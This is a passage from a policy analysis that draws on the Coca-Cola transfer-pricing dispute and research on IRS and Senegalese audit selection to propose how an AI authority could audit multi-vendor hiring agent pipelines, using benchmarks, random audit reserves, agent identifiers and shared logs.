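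The government replies that the 1996 agreement settled the tax only up to 1995. For later years, the agreement promised that Coca-Cola wouldn't face penalties for using the formula, and the IRS has kept that promise. This is a good reading of the text, because a promise about penalties would have been almost pointless if the IRS could never challenge the formula itself.

Coca-Cola's case is stronger on consistency. Its lawyer, Gregory Garre, told the Eleventh Circuit appeals court on 25 June 2026 that the IRS still applies the old formula to 11 of the 18 supply points. Garre accepted that the IRS could change its method but said it had to give notice first. Jennifer Rubin, for the government, answered that tax law requires no notice and that every bill for unpaid tax is retroactive. According to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*,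 several judges pressed Garre on the lack of evidence about how the two groups of supply points differed. If the 11 do different work from the other seven, treating them differently may be reasonable.

A smaller part of the case concerns Brazil, where the law restricted the royalties that Coca-Cola's subsidiary could pay. The Tax Court held in 2023 that the IRS could tax the parent as if it had received the blocked royalties. In October 2025, a different appeals court rejected that approach in a case brought by the manufacturer 3M. The Eleventh Circuit doesn't have to follow that decision, and the government has urged it not to (Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026)). If the court does follow it, Coca-Cola could recover some of its money even if the bottler benchmark survives.

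The appeal was still open on 27 October 2026, when 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coca-Cola Q3 2026* (2026) listed it among the company's risks. The court seems not to have ruled since.

### Where the time went

The dates in Coca-Cola's report show how little of the delay came from the trial.

| Stage of the Coca-Cola dispute | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| End of the first disputed tax year to the IRS's bill (September 2015) | 7 years 9 months |
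| Bill to the start of the trial (March 2018) | 2 years 6 months |
| Trial | Under 3 months |
| End of the trial to the main opinion (November 2020) | 2 years 6 months |
| Main opinion to the final decision (August 2024) | 3 years 8 months |
| Final decision to the appeal hearing (June 2026) | 1 year 11 months |

Complexity probably explains some of the audit's length and much of the time the judge needed, but less of the other delays. In Coca-Cola's case, part of the delay after the main opinion came from waiting for the Tax Court's ruling in 3M's case, which the judge then followed on Brazil. In Microsoft's case, a motion about documents was pending before a judge for almost three years. Complexity slowed both disputes, but it hasn't caused the IRS to lose either one.

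Delay was also expensive for Coca-Cola. The final decision set the extra tax at $2.7 billion, and interest more than doubled the total to $6.0 billion. The company paid in September 2024 to stop the interest and will get the money back, with interest, if it wins. If it loses and the IRS applies the same method to 2010 through 2025, Coca-Cola estimates that it could owe about $14 billion more.

Coca-Cola has set aside $529 million, less than 3% of the combined $20 billion, because it thinks it will probably win. A partnership that outlasts the three-year limit escapes the tax completely, but a company in Coca-Cola's position gains from delay only if the extra time helps it win or if it earns more on the money than the IRS charges in interest. AI fines don't usually accrue interest while a case is open, so delay could be more attractive to the companies behind a hiring pipeline.

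### A benchmark for a hiring pipeline

An AI authority could use a similar shortcut. Suppose it asks experienced recruiters with no ties to the three hiring companies to assess a sample of an employer's applicants, and 20% of those they consider qualified are over 50. If the pipeline has shortlisted 500 people, about 100 of them should be over 50. Chance would rarely change that number by more than about 18. If only 40 are over 50, the authority has good evidence that something is wrong before reading any of the agents' messages to each other.

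This needs only the applications and the shortlists, which the employer should have, so the vendors can't block it by refusing to cooperate. It could also reveal a fault in the search agent if the authority compared the people the agent found with everyone in the region who does that kind of work.

But the benchmark has to be independent. A rival's pipeline would be a poor choice, because it may run on the same model and turn away the same older applicants. The IRS had an advantage here because the bottlers were separate businesses with their own profits.

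A benchmark also can't show which agent caused the gap. The IRS didn't have this problem because Coca-Cola's parent company was the obvious party to bill. A court would also have to let the authority rely on the comparison unless the companies could explain the gap. Without deference like the Tax Court gave the IRS, the authority might have to reconstruct the pipeline anyway.

### The audits nobody hears about

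Famous disputes are a poor sample of how tax authorities handle complex companies. US law keeps audits confidential, so the public mostly learns of one when a company discloses it or somebody goes to court. The cases that become known therefore tend to involve enormous sums and a company willing to fight. Caplin & Drysdale's *Coke Concentrate* calls the Coca-Cola ruling the biggest IRS win in decades, so it is not a typical outcome.

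The earlier audits of the same two companies were probably more typical. The IRS audited Microsoft and proposed a modest change. It audited Coca-Cola's use of the formula for 11 tax years and accepted it every time. If the IRS had stopped there, few people would have heard of either case, and the records would show both as completed audits of complex multinationals. If the IRS is right about what these companies owed, those audits missed billions of dollars.

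## How the method of choosing audits favours simple or complex cases

The IRS won its case against Coca-Cola only because it had first decided that the company's prices were worth years of work. Every authority with more cases than its staff can examine makes such choices, often using a risk score, which ranks cases by how likely or how large a violation seems. Two authorities with the same facts can make opposite choices if they rank cases by different criteria.

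### Three ways to rank the same two cases

Suppose an authority is choosing whether to audit the CV scorer or the three-company pipeline. An audit of the scorer has a 0.6 chance of finding a violation, the violation would do 1 unit of harm, and the audit would take 1 unit of staff time. An audit of the pipeline has a 0.3 chance of finding a violation, but the violation would do 10 units of harm and the audit would take 20 units of staff time.

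| The authority ranks by | CV scorer | Pipeline | It audits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a violation | 0.6 | 0.3 | CV scorer |
| Expected harm found (chance × harm) | 0.6 | 3.0 | Pipeline |
| Expected harm found per unit of cost | 0.6 | 0.15 | CV scorer |

Ranking by harm per unit of cost may look like an excuse to avoid hard work, but it makes sense when staff are scarce. For the price of one pipeline audit, the authority can audit 20 scorers and expect to find 12 units of harm instead of 3. Under this rule, the complex case comes first only if:

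complex harm ÷ simple harm > (simple chance ÷ complex chance) × (complex cost ÷ simple cost)

Here the right-hand side is 2 × 20 = 40, so the pipeline's violation would have to do more than 40 times as much harm as the scorer's. It does only ten times as much. If the authority ignored cost, more than twice as much harm would be enough.

The same rule can also put the pipeline first. This would happen if better tools cut the cost of auditing it to less than 5 units. It would also happen if the fault were in an interview agent that five employers used and one audit fixed it for all of them, because the harm would then be 50 units. Even without these changes, once the authority has audited the most suspicious scorers and the next one has only a 0.1 chance of a violation, the pipeline is the better use of its time.

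An AI authority will struggle to use any rule for choosing audits that takes harm into account, since an unfair job rejection has no agreed value, but it can count the violations it finds. If its superiors judge it by how many it finds with a given staff, auditing the scorer is 40 times as attractive as auditing the pipeline, because it yields 0.6 violations per unit of cost rather than 0.015. The EU's AI Office seems to have paid more attention to possible harm when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents, but a written question is also much cheaper than an audit.

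### What the rankings did to American taxpayers

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, found that the choice of ranking had effects in US tax data much like those in the example. Working with the Treasury and the IRS, they used 71,900 personal tax returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and audited line by line. The results therefore include people the IRS would normally never have looked at.

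The study compares taxpayers by income, which is a rough stand-in for complexity because the IRS audits many low-income people by mail, often over a single tax credit, and is more likely to send examiners to meet high earners in person.

The highest earners were the most likely to understate their tax, and they understated it by the largest average amount. But in 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group earning less than about $1 million.

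Black and colleagues trained several models on three quarters of the returns and used the rest to simulate an IRS that could audit 0.644% of all taxpayers, its average rate at the time. Some models, called classifiers, predicted the chance that a return understated the tax by more than $200. Others predicted the amount of the understatement. In each simulation, the IRS audited the returns with the highest predictions.

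| How the simulated IRS chose returns | Tax found | Audits with no change | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, simpler classifier | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $210 million |
| Random forest classifier | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $80 million |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | $4.1 billion | 4.2% | $80 million |
| Random forest predicting amounts | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $500 million |
| Gradient boosting predicting amounts | $10.2 billion | 20.0% | $500 million |
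| Perfect knowledge of every return | $29.4 billion | 0% | $330 million |

Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, which lets them pick up patterns that a simpler model misses. As classifiers they were very accurate, and fewer than one in 20 of the audits they chose found nothing. But they moved audits from high earners to middle earners. The random forest chose nobody from the top fifth of incomes, and it found only half as much tax as an older type of model similar to the kind the IRS has historically used.

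When the same methods predicted amounts, the tax found rose to about $10 billion, compared with an average of about $3.6 billion for the two flexible classifiers and $6.1 billion for the older model. Audits moved back to high earners, and their spread across incomes came close to what perfect knowledge would produce. However, fewer than a quarter of the individual returns selected were the ones perfect knowledge would have picked.

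However, 20% to 23% of audits changed nothing. The IRS treats the share of such audits, the no-change rate, as a key measure of how well it selects returns, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). A manager who wanted the lowest possible no-change rate would choose the random forest classifier and give up $7 billion.

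Black and colleagues also tried keeping the random forest classifier but requiring the simulated IRS to audit each income group at least as often as the group below it. This reduced the tax found by only $50 million. But the simulated IRS met the requirement in the way that lost the least tax, by auditing every group from the fourth tenth of incomes upwards at the same rate, and it still found only $3 billion. An AI authority that set itself a quota of pipelines to audit could have the same problem, because its staff might fill the quota with the easiest pipelines they could find.

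### When the budget is in dollars

The simulation in the table limited the number of audits but not their cost, whereas a real tax authority has a fixed budget. The audits chosen by predicted amount would have cost four times what the IRS was spending on these audits, which Black and colleagues put at about $125 million a year, counting only examiners' time. They estimated that an audit in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind.

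With a budget of $125 million, predicting amounts no longer had an advantage. The simulated IRS found $2.2 billion when it audited the largest predicted amounts first until the money ran out, compared with $3.7 billion when it used the random forest classifier. Starting with the largest amounts found less because it used up the budget on a small number of expensive audits.

Ranking audits by the predicted amount divided by the cost of the audit, highest first, found much more, $21.1 billion, but almost everyone audited had a low income. The third ranking in the worked example used the same method and had the same effect.

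The $21.1 billion figure probably makes cheap audits look better than they are. It combines the tax that examiners found in line-by-line research audits with the cost of ordinary audits, many of which the IRS conducts by mail. A letter about one tax credit wouldn't uncover everything that a line-by-line audit would.

Mail audits also look productive partly because the IRS decides against taxpayers who don't reply. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of the earned income tax credit, which goes to low-paid workers. In up to 75% of these audits, the IRS decided against the taxpayer because its letter came back undelivered, or because the taxpayer didn't reply or sent too little evidence. By contrast, when the IRS wrote to partnerships in 2023 about their balance sheets, it audited none of the 163 that never answered.

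Complex audits can be worth their high cost. In Hess and colleagues' data, the IRS assessed $20 per dollar spent auditing complex partnerships, twice the figure for simple ones, though most of those partnerships were small.

The cost of an audit also depends on whom an authority employs. Between 2010 and 2019, the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who do mail audits and 25% to 40% of those who do audits in person. Audit rates fell furthest for people earning $1 million to $5 million, from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016. If an AI authority hires only people who can check documents, document checks will be its cheapest audits, and it may conclude that they are also the best.

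### Cases that are hard to predict

A classifier can steer an authority away from complex cases just because their violations are harder to predict, even when those cases cost no more to audit and break the rules more often.

Suppose 50 of 100 CV scorers and 80 of 100 pipelines break the law. The scorers' documents are informative, so a model can sort the scorers into 50 with a 90% chance of a violation and 50 with a 10% chance. The pipelines' documents contain almost no useful information, so the model gives each pipeline an 80% chance. An authority with time for 50 audits will choose the 50 scorers at 90% and find about 45 violations. It will audit no pipelines, even though they break the law more often than scorers do.

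The authority has done nothing wrong by its own standard, because auditing 50 pipelines would have found only 40 violations. Black and colleagues suggest that this effect may partly explain why their classifiers avoided high earners. They didn't test it separately from other explanations, but they think it could also apply outside tax, for instance to how police and prosecutors treat white-collar crime.

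Predicting harm instead of the chance of a violation solves the problem only if the pipelines' violations are more harmful than the scorers'. If all violations are equally harmful, the authority still picks the scorers. Better information would help in either case. Black and colleagues give the example of foreign banks that report their customers' income to the tax authority, which makes high earners easier to predict. If similar information let the model sort the 100 pipelines into 80 with a 95% chance of a violation and 20 with a 20% chance, the authority would audit pipelines first.

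This gives companies a reason to be vague. A pipeline company that publishes little will look average, and an authority that audits from the top of its list down may never reach the average cases.

### Learning from cases that nobody audited

Most authorities have records of cases their own staff chose to audit, rather than 71,900 random audits. A model trained on those records learns which of the chosen cases turned out to be violations, but learns nothing directly about the cases staff didn't choose. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

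A model used to choose audits could permanently underestimate how often pipelines violate the rules. Suppose an authority audits five pipelines in its first year, and each audit has a 30% chance of finding a violation. The chance that all five find nothing is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If that happens, a model trained on the results will probably rate pipelines as safe, the authority will stop auditing them, and no new results will correct the rating. If the authority instead finds four violations, it will audit more pipelines and soon learn that the true rate is lower. Underestimates of a group's violation rate are therefore more likely to last than overestimates.

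Past audits can still help an authority choose new ones. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues trained a model on tax audits that Italian officials had chosen, none of them at random. They estimated that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with as many chosen by the model would raise the evasion found by as much as 38%. But they studied sole proprietors, a large group that officials already audited. An AI authority could probably get similar gains among CV scorers long before it had enough audits of pipelines to learn from.

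Random audits can also reveal effects that last beyond the audit. Pakistan assigned its income tax audits completely at random in some years, and *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) uses those years to design a rule for choosing taxpayers. The rule counts the tax that an audit recovers, its cost, and its long-run effect on tax revenue. The worked example left out long-run effects. If auditing one pipeline made its owners more careful for years, the audit would be worth more than the 3 units of harm it was likely to find.

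Even a random audit shows only what the examiner finds. The IRS adjusts the results of its random audits upwards to allow for evasion that examiners missed. GAO reported in 2024 that this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. If the adjustment is right, these thorough audits found only about half of the tax lost to underreporting. GAO also criticised the IRS for not analysing why examiners had missed so much.

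Earlier research that Black and colleagues cite suggests that these audits are especially likely to miss evasion by high earners, so their models may still have underestimated how much those people owed. Pipeline audits would have the same problem. If examiners can't find a fault that appears only when three agents work together, a random sample of pipelines will look cleaner than it is, and so will every pipeline that a model scores afterwards.

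### The IRS's models for partnerships

The IRS has had most of these problems with partnerships. Since 2018, it has used a model that sorts the returns of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets into low, medium and high risk. The model scored 249,464 returns for 2020, and by April 2023 it had led to almost 400 audits, more than any other source for that year. A 2023 GAO report found serious weaknesses in how the IRS had built this model and a newer one.

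The IRS tested the models by asking its own experts whether they agreed with the scores on returns that the models had rated as fairly risky. This can reveal false alarms but not violations in returns that the models scored as safe, because nobody looked at those. GAO said the IRS should have used a representative sample of all the returns. Officials replied that this would have been very costly.

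The experts had also supplied many of the models' assumptions, such as how much weight each warning sign should get in the newer model. The IRS hadn't checked these assumptions against the results of real audits. One of them, the older model's assumption that unusual returns should be flagged, may be backwards, because a study the IRS cited suggests that partnerships copy others that have cut their tax by breaking the rules. If 60% of property partnerships claimed a dubious deduction, for example, the honest ones would look unusual.

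The IRS also lacked a detailed plan for feeding audit results back into the models. It audited so few large partnerships that it couldn't have fed back much anyway.

Even a good feedback system might not have shown whether the models were worse at complex cases, because the IRS tracked partnership audits with only three codes, and one code covered every partnership with 11 or more partners. A family business with 12 owners got the same code as a network with a million partners. Officials told GAO that people at the agency often used "complexity" and "size" interchangeably.

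The newer model adds a machine-learning algorithm to rules from accounting and tax law. The IRS used it to check 282,884 returns for 2021 and eventually chose the 82 whose audits have found little so far, according to CFO Brew's *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* (2026). The IRS usually runs such models several times, but it ran this one only once for that year, so it may never have run it on partnerships that filed late.

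TIGTA found in 2025 that the IRS's newer models learn from current tax returns and don't use past audit results, so they can't inherit earlier examiners' blind spots. But such a model can only learn what an ordinary return looks like, and an unusual return may be legal. A complex partnership that is unusual in many harmless ways could therefore get a high score and be audited needlessly. The IRS also had no process for checking whether its AI models chose better cases than its older methods had.

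Some of this has probably improved. The IRS agreed to use audit results to refine its models, though it warned that this depended on staffing. GAO now lists its recommendation about representative samples as implemented. Those changes came too late to affect the choice of the 82 returns.

### Combining targeted and random audits

The IRS has traditionally used separate audits to measure how much tax people fail to report and to collect money. For the first purpose it picks about 15,000 individual returns a year at random, though the number has been falling. For the second it uses targeted audits. Random audits are unpopular because they burden honest people and bring in little money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, looked for a way to do both jobs with the same audits.

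The method first uses a model to predict how much tax each return understates. The authority can reserve some of its audits for the returns with the highest predictions. For the rest, it sorts returns into groups with similar predictions and draws a group at random, favouring those with higher predictions. It then picks a return at random from that group and repeats the process until it has used up its audits. A setting guarantees each group a minimum chance of being drawn, so the authority never completely ignores a kind of return that the model considers safe.

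Because the authority knows each return's chance of selection, it can use the results to estimate violations among everyone. A return with a one in ten chance stands for ten returns. Suppose an AI authority has 100 systems with high scores and 900 with low scores. It gives each high-scoring system a one in two chance of an audit and each low-scoring system a one in 30 chance. It does 50 audits in the first group and finds 20 violations, then does 30 in the second and finds three. Its estimate is:

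(20 × 2) + (3 × 30) = 130 violations among 1,000 systems

More than two thirds of the estimated violations are in the group that the model classified as safe. An authority that did only targeted audits would have missed them.

The example also shows the method's weakness, because one more violation in the second group would raise the estimate by 30. Henderson and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested their method on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, with a simulated budget of 600 audits a year.

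| How the simulated IRS chose returns | Tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions and some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Henderson and colleagues' lottery | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

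The lottery found 7% less tax than pure targeting but more than three times as much as random audits. It also removed nearly all the bias, so its estimates were right on average. But a single estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter. In a typical run, the simple mixture of targeted and random audits came closer to the truth, because its estimates varied much less.

Henderson and colleagues still prefer the lottery because US government guidelines have called for unbiased estimates. Their preference is reasonable, since an authority can calculate roughly how far chance might have skewed a lottery's estimate but may not notice a model's bias. But if an authority mainly wants to avoid large mistakes, adding a few random audits to its usual ones looks nearly as good and is much easier to explain.

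A more important limit for complex cases is that the test fixed the number of audits at 600 a year, whatever each one cost. In the data Black and colleagues used, differences in cost pushed audits back to low earners. An authority that used the lottery for pipelines would occasionally draw a case that took as long as 20 others, and its managers would have to resist the temptation to skip it.

### Inspectors and a formula in Senegal

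In an experiment reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), Senegal's tax authority let inspectors choose half of its annual audit programme, as they normally would, and used a risk score to choose the other half. The selected firms accounted for 24% of the corporate tax revenue of the participating offices, according to *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), an earlier paper on the experiment.

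Each method was used to choose half of the full audits, in which inspectors visit the firm. For desk audits, which inspectors do from the office, each inspector chose 45% of the cases, 45% were chosen by score, and 10% were chosen at random.

Audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and they found 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, although reducing corruption is one of the usual arguments for taking such choices away from officials.

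Bachas and colleagues think that the inspectors knew things the data didn't contain, that choosing firms to audit is a complex task, and that the authority's data were too limited for any formula to do it well. They calculated that even choosing firms with a machine-learning model would have uncovered only moderately more evasion, which supports their view that the data were a bigger obstacle than the simplicity of the score.

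The size of the difference is uncertain. Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89% in the first version of their abstract and later revised it to 47%. Some of the shortfall may also reflect audits that never happened. If inspectors carried out 80% of the audits they had chosen and 63% of those selected using the score, and every completed audit found the same amount, the score's half of the programme would find 21% less evasion even though its selections were just as good.

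In an overview of such trials, the International Growth Centre (IGC) calls the failure to carry out audits the main bottleneck in Senegal. Inspectors may have doubted cases they hadn't picked, or they may have preferred their own. A formula that puts pipelines at the top of the list won't achieve much if staff keep postponing those audits. The inspectors in Senegal tended to choose larger firms, so experienced people won't necessarily pick the small and easy cases when the choice is left to them.

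IGC also describes an Indian state where machine learning was good at spotting ghost firms, which exist only on paper. Its accurate warnings didn't necessarily lead to more enforcement, because the signs of a fake firm the models detected didn't always amount to a violation officials could act on. An AI authority could have the same problem with a score that flags pipelines for poor records or many vendors.

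Formulas can also outperform officials, even in the same country. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared the two during Senegal's first digital property tax census and found that algorithms valued homes more accurately and more fairly. Officials undervalued expensive homes, mostly because they knew too little about them, not because they colluded with the owners. But according to a World Bank article on the study, the models also had difficulty valuing expensive homes, whose value depends partly on features missing from the data.

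The two Senegalese studies are fairly compatible. Much of what makes a house valuable is visible from the street, while a firm that evades tax tries to hide it. A CV scorer is more like the house, since an authority can record most of what matters about it, and a formula should be able to rank many scorers consistently. A pipeline is more like the firm, and a new AI authority will have neither good data on pipelines nor inspectors who have spent years examining them, so both methods will probably lead to poor choices at first.

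## Proposals for bringing agent pipelines within reach of audits

Researchers and officials have proposed ways to make pipelines easier to audit, mostly by changing what companies must record and who is accountable for the result. With the introduction's invented figures, raising any one of the six stages to the CV scorer's level would increase the pipeline's chance of a sanction from 2.1% to at most 3.0%. A proposal that fixes only one stage would therefore achieve little on its own.

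### One company that answers for the whole pipeline

When three vendors can each blame the other two, the law could make one company responsible in advance. The authority would question and fine that company whichever agent was at fault, much as the IRS can now assess tax on a partnership itself under the 2015 law. This would mainly fix the last stage, the sanction, but it would also give the company a reason to test the agents together.

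Testing models together can reveal problems that separate tests would miss. Nugteren cites an experiment in which two language models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The experiment was about deliberate misuse, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

Singapore has come closest to adopting the idea. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, including those from outside vendors. In the hiring example, the employer would be accountable. But compliance with the framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out, and organisations were already legally accountable for what their agents do.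 The EU's AI Act clearly makes one company responsible for a whole pipeline only when one company sells it.

The main objection is that an employer can't control what it can't see. Nugteren would instead divide responsibility according to what each company can observe. Model developers would document how their models behave with other models, or say that they hadn't tested this. The companies that build and use the systems would do most of the testing, because they see the real setting.

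The reply is that an accountable company can demand more information from its vendors. IMDA advises organisations to ask vendors for logs of the tools agents use and a separate identity for each agent. If a vendor refuses, IMDA advises looking for an alternative or giving the agent less to do. The drug company MSD, one of the framework's case studies, by default restricts agents in a vendor's software to that vendor's products.

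MSD has 75,000 employees and plenty of bargaining power, whereas a shop with 20 staff will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Nugteren's proposal for official purchasing templates that require logs and agent identities would help small buyers somewhat. It would also be fairer to hold responsible any company that connects the agents as a business, and the employer only if it connected them itself. Lawmakers would then have to stop vendors from using a firm with no assets to connect their agents and take the blame, perhaps by making the vendors pay any fine the firm can't.

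### A list of what the agents do

*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that a provider start by making a full list of its agent's external actions, the data that flows through it, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Most agents have much the same design, a language model that can use tools, so an authority learns little from a description of the design. An agent that summarises meetings and one that screens CVs may be technically identical, but the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to the second.

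For the three-company pipeline, a short version might look like this:

| Agent | Outside actions | Data it passes on | Connected systems | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks up possible candidates | Profiles, to the interview agent | Professional networks, CV databases | Everyone who could do the job, including people it never finds |
| Interview | Messages candidates and questions them | Notes, to the ranking agent | Email, calendar, chat | Everyone it contacts |
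| Ranking | Picks five people and emails the rest | A shortlist, to the recruiter | The employer's recruitment software | Everyone whose notes it receives |

This would let an authority see from the actions that the law covers the pipeline, and an examiner would know where to look without first learning how each agent works. The last column is especially useful because it includes the people the search agent missed.

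Nannini and colleagues also suggest sorting actions into four levels: domain, business process, type of decision and single action. An email rejecting one applicant would come under "rejecting an applicant", then recruitment, then employment. Each action would inherit the risk labels of the levels above it. They designed this to decide when a person should step in, but an examiner could also use it to ask all three companies for every action under "rejecting an applicant".

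No authority appears to require an inventory like this. EU data-protection law requires many organisations to record why they use personal data, whose data it is and who receives it, which covers part of the inventory. Singapore's framework recommends a central catalogue of agents and their permissions, but that catalogue does not show whom the agents affect.

The list of an agent's tools could be wrong within a week, because agents can pick up new tools while they run. A company can keep the list accurate by blocking any tool that isn't on it. IMDA recommends such limits over written instructions to the agent, which are less reliable. Blocking works well for an agent with six approved tools but badly for one that operates a web browser, because "browser" is a single entry that covers almost anything a person could do online.

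### Identifiers and shared records

Even if each company kept a perfect inventory, an examiner might still be unable to follow one applicant through all three agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this to shared systems that would tie an agent's actions to its user or another responsible party. Nugteren wants European standards bodies to run pilots and then write rules for verifiable identifiers and for logs that work across companies.

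In the hiring pipeline, the interview agent could sign its notes with its own identifier and add a case number for the applicant. The ranking agent would log both when the notes arrived. An examiner could then match the two logs, and the interview company couldn't easily deny having sent the notes. This would help authorities discover which agents work together and help examiners find the fault.

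Tax authorities do something similar when they compare a person's tax return with reports from employers and banks. There is strong evidence that this works. The IRS estimated that from 2014 to 2016, people misreported about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but 55% of income that was subject to little or no reporting by anyone else.

People with unreported income may differ from employees in other ways, and withholding probably explains some of the gap too. But a Danish experiment found a similar pattern. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the tax authority had randomly chosen for a thorough audit. Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party reported and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Audits and warning letters later raised the income people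 reported themselves, but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion to deter.

The benefits are smaller when outsiders report only part of what matters. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (*Dodging the Taxman*, 2017) studied firms in Ecuador that had declared less revenue than other sources suggested. After the tax authority wrote to them, the firms declared more revenue, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar, so they paid little more tax. Shared records of agents could have a similar gap, because they would cover everyone who received a case number but not the people the search agent never found.

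Reports also tend to be more honest when the two sides have opposing interests. An employer can usually deduct wages from its taxable profit, so it has a reason to report them in full. The interview and ranking companies would each want to blame the other for an unfair shortlist, which should discourage them from covering for each other. But both could lose the customer if the authority finds anything wrong, so their interests only partly conflict.

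American partnerships are a less encouraging comparison. Although they report each partner's share of income to the IRS, examiners still struggle to trace money through tiers of partnerships. Identifiers and reports make tracing possible, but someone has to join the records, preferably with software.

#### What the US standards agency has done

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on part of this. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments on how companies should identify agents and control their access. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

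NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for one task. The answer matters to auditors because, if an agent's identity disappears when it finishes an interview, an examiner who arrives a year later needs a record of which company the agent belonged to.

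NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people often share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish who did what. If a recruiter's agent rejects applicants under the recruiter's login, the log will show that the recruiter rejected them. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, bound to the person or system that operates it. It considers existing standards a good starting point for agents inside companies, but finds the problem harder for consumers' agents, which a business may not be able to tell apart from people.

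*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in late October with principles for designing such systems. In November, the centre was still planning its demonstration project and inviting comments on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), to help decide whether a demonstration was the right approach. None of this is binding, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers ask for. The work is also mainly about security, and an agent whose identity is managed perfectly can still discriminate against older applicants.

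Companies have barely started, since almost none of the agents in the AI Agent Index signed their web requests.

#### The privacy objection

Joined records would let someone reconstruct an applicant's whole job search, including interview answers and low scores from employers they never met. Chan, Ezell and colleagues themselves discuss the risks to privacy and of concentrating power in whoever holds the information. IMDA adds that agents sharing memory and context are more likely to log sensitive data by accident or pass it to a less secure agent.

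Much of this risk comes from putting the records in one place, which isn't necessary. Each company could keep its own log, with only the case number in common, and the authority could join the logs for the cases it investigates. The applicant's age is a harder problem, because a company that deletes it to protect privacy also makes age discrimination difficult to detect. An authority could still test for it by submitting its own matched applications, or by asking a sample of real applicants for their ages.

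### A reserve of random audits

Even with good records, an authority that audits only the most suspicious cases may never look at pipelines, or may stop after a few of them turn out clean. It could prevent this by reserving some audits for randomly chosen pipelines. The authority could also use the results to estimate how common violations are among pipelines, provided that examiners can find them.

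The number of audits an authority needs depends on the claim it wants to make. Suppose 5% of pipelines break the law and examiners catch every violation in the pipelines they audit. The chance that one random audit finds nothing is 0.95, and for 59 in a row it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if an authority does 59 random audits and finds no violations, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of pipelines break the law.

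If examiners catch only half of the violations, each audit has a 2.5% chance of finding one, and the authority needs 119 clean audits. In general:

audits needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *v* × *d*), rounded up

Here *v* is the violation rate the authority wants to rule out and *d* is the share of violations that its audits catch.

| To show that fewer than this share violate | Clean audits needed if examiners catch every violation | If they catch half |
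|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |

These figures assume many pipelines. If there were only 200 and the examiners were perfect, 51 clean audits would be enough to support the 5% claim.

If 2% of pipelines break the law, perfect examiners have a 70% chance of finding at least one violation in 59 audits. The authority then couldn't claim that fewer than 5% of pipelines break the law, even though this is true. A plan that allows for one violation needs 93 audits.

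The case for auditing some agent pipelines at random comes mostly from tax, where the IRS already audits some individuals at random. No AI authority appears to have announced that it will set aside audits for randomly chosen pipelines, but some companies do something similar with their own agents. Dayos, an automation firm described in IMDA's framework, lets an agent close 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly checks a cross-section of them.

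The best argument against a random reserve is the staff time it would take. If two examiners need three months to audit one pipeline, 59 audits take almost 30 years of staff time and 119 take about 60. An authority that did ten of these audits a year would need six years to reach 59, and by then its findings on the first pipelines would be long out of date. Random selection would also subject many companies to audits when they had done nothing wrong.

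A less ambitious target makes the cost easier to defend. The same authority could do 14 audits in under a year and a half, enough to distinguish a mostly compliant industry from one where a fifth of pipelines break the law. If it found several violations before finishing the sample, it would already know that it needed to audit more pipelines.

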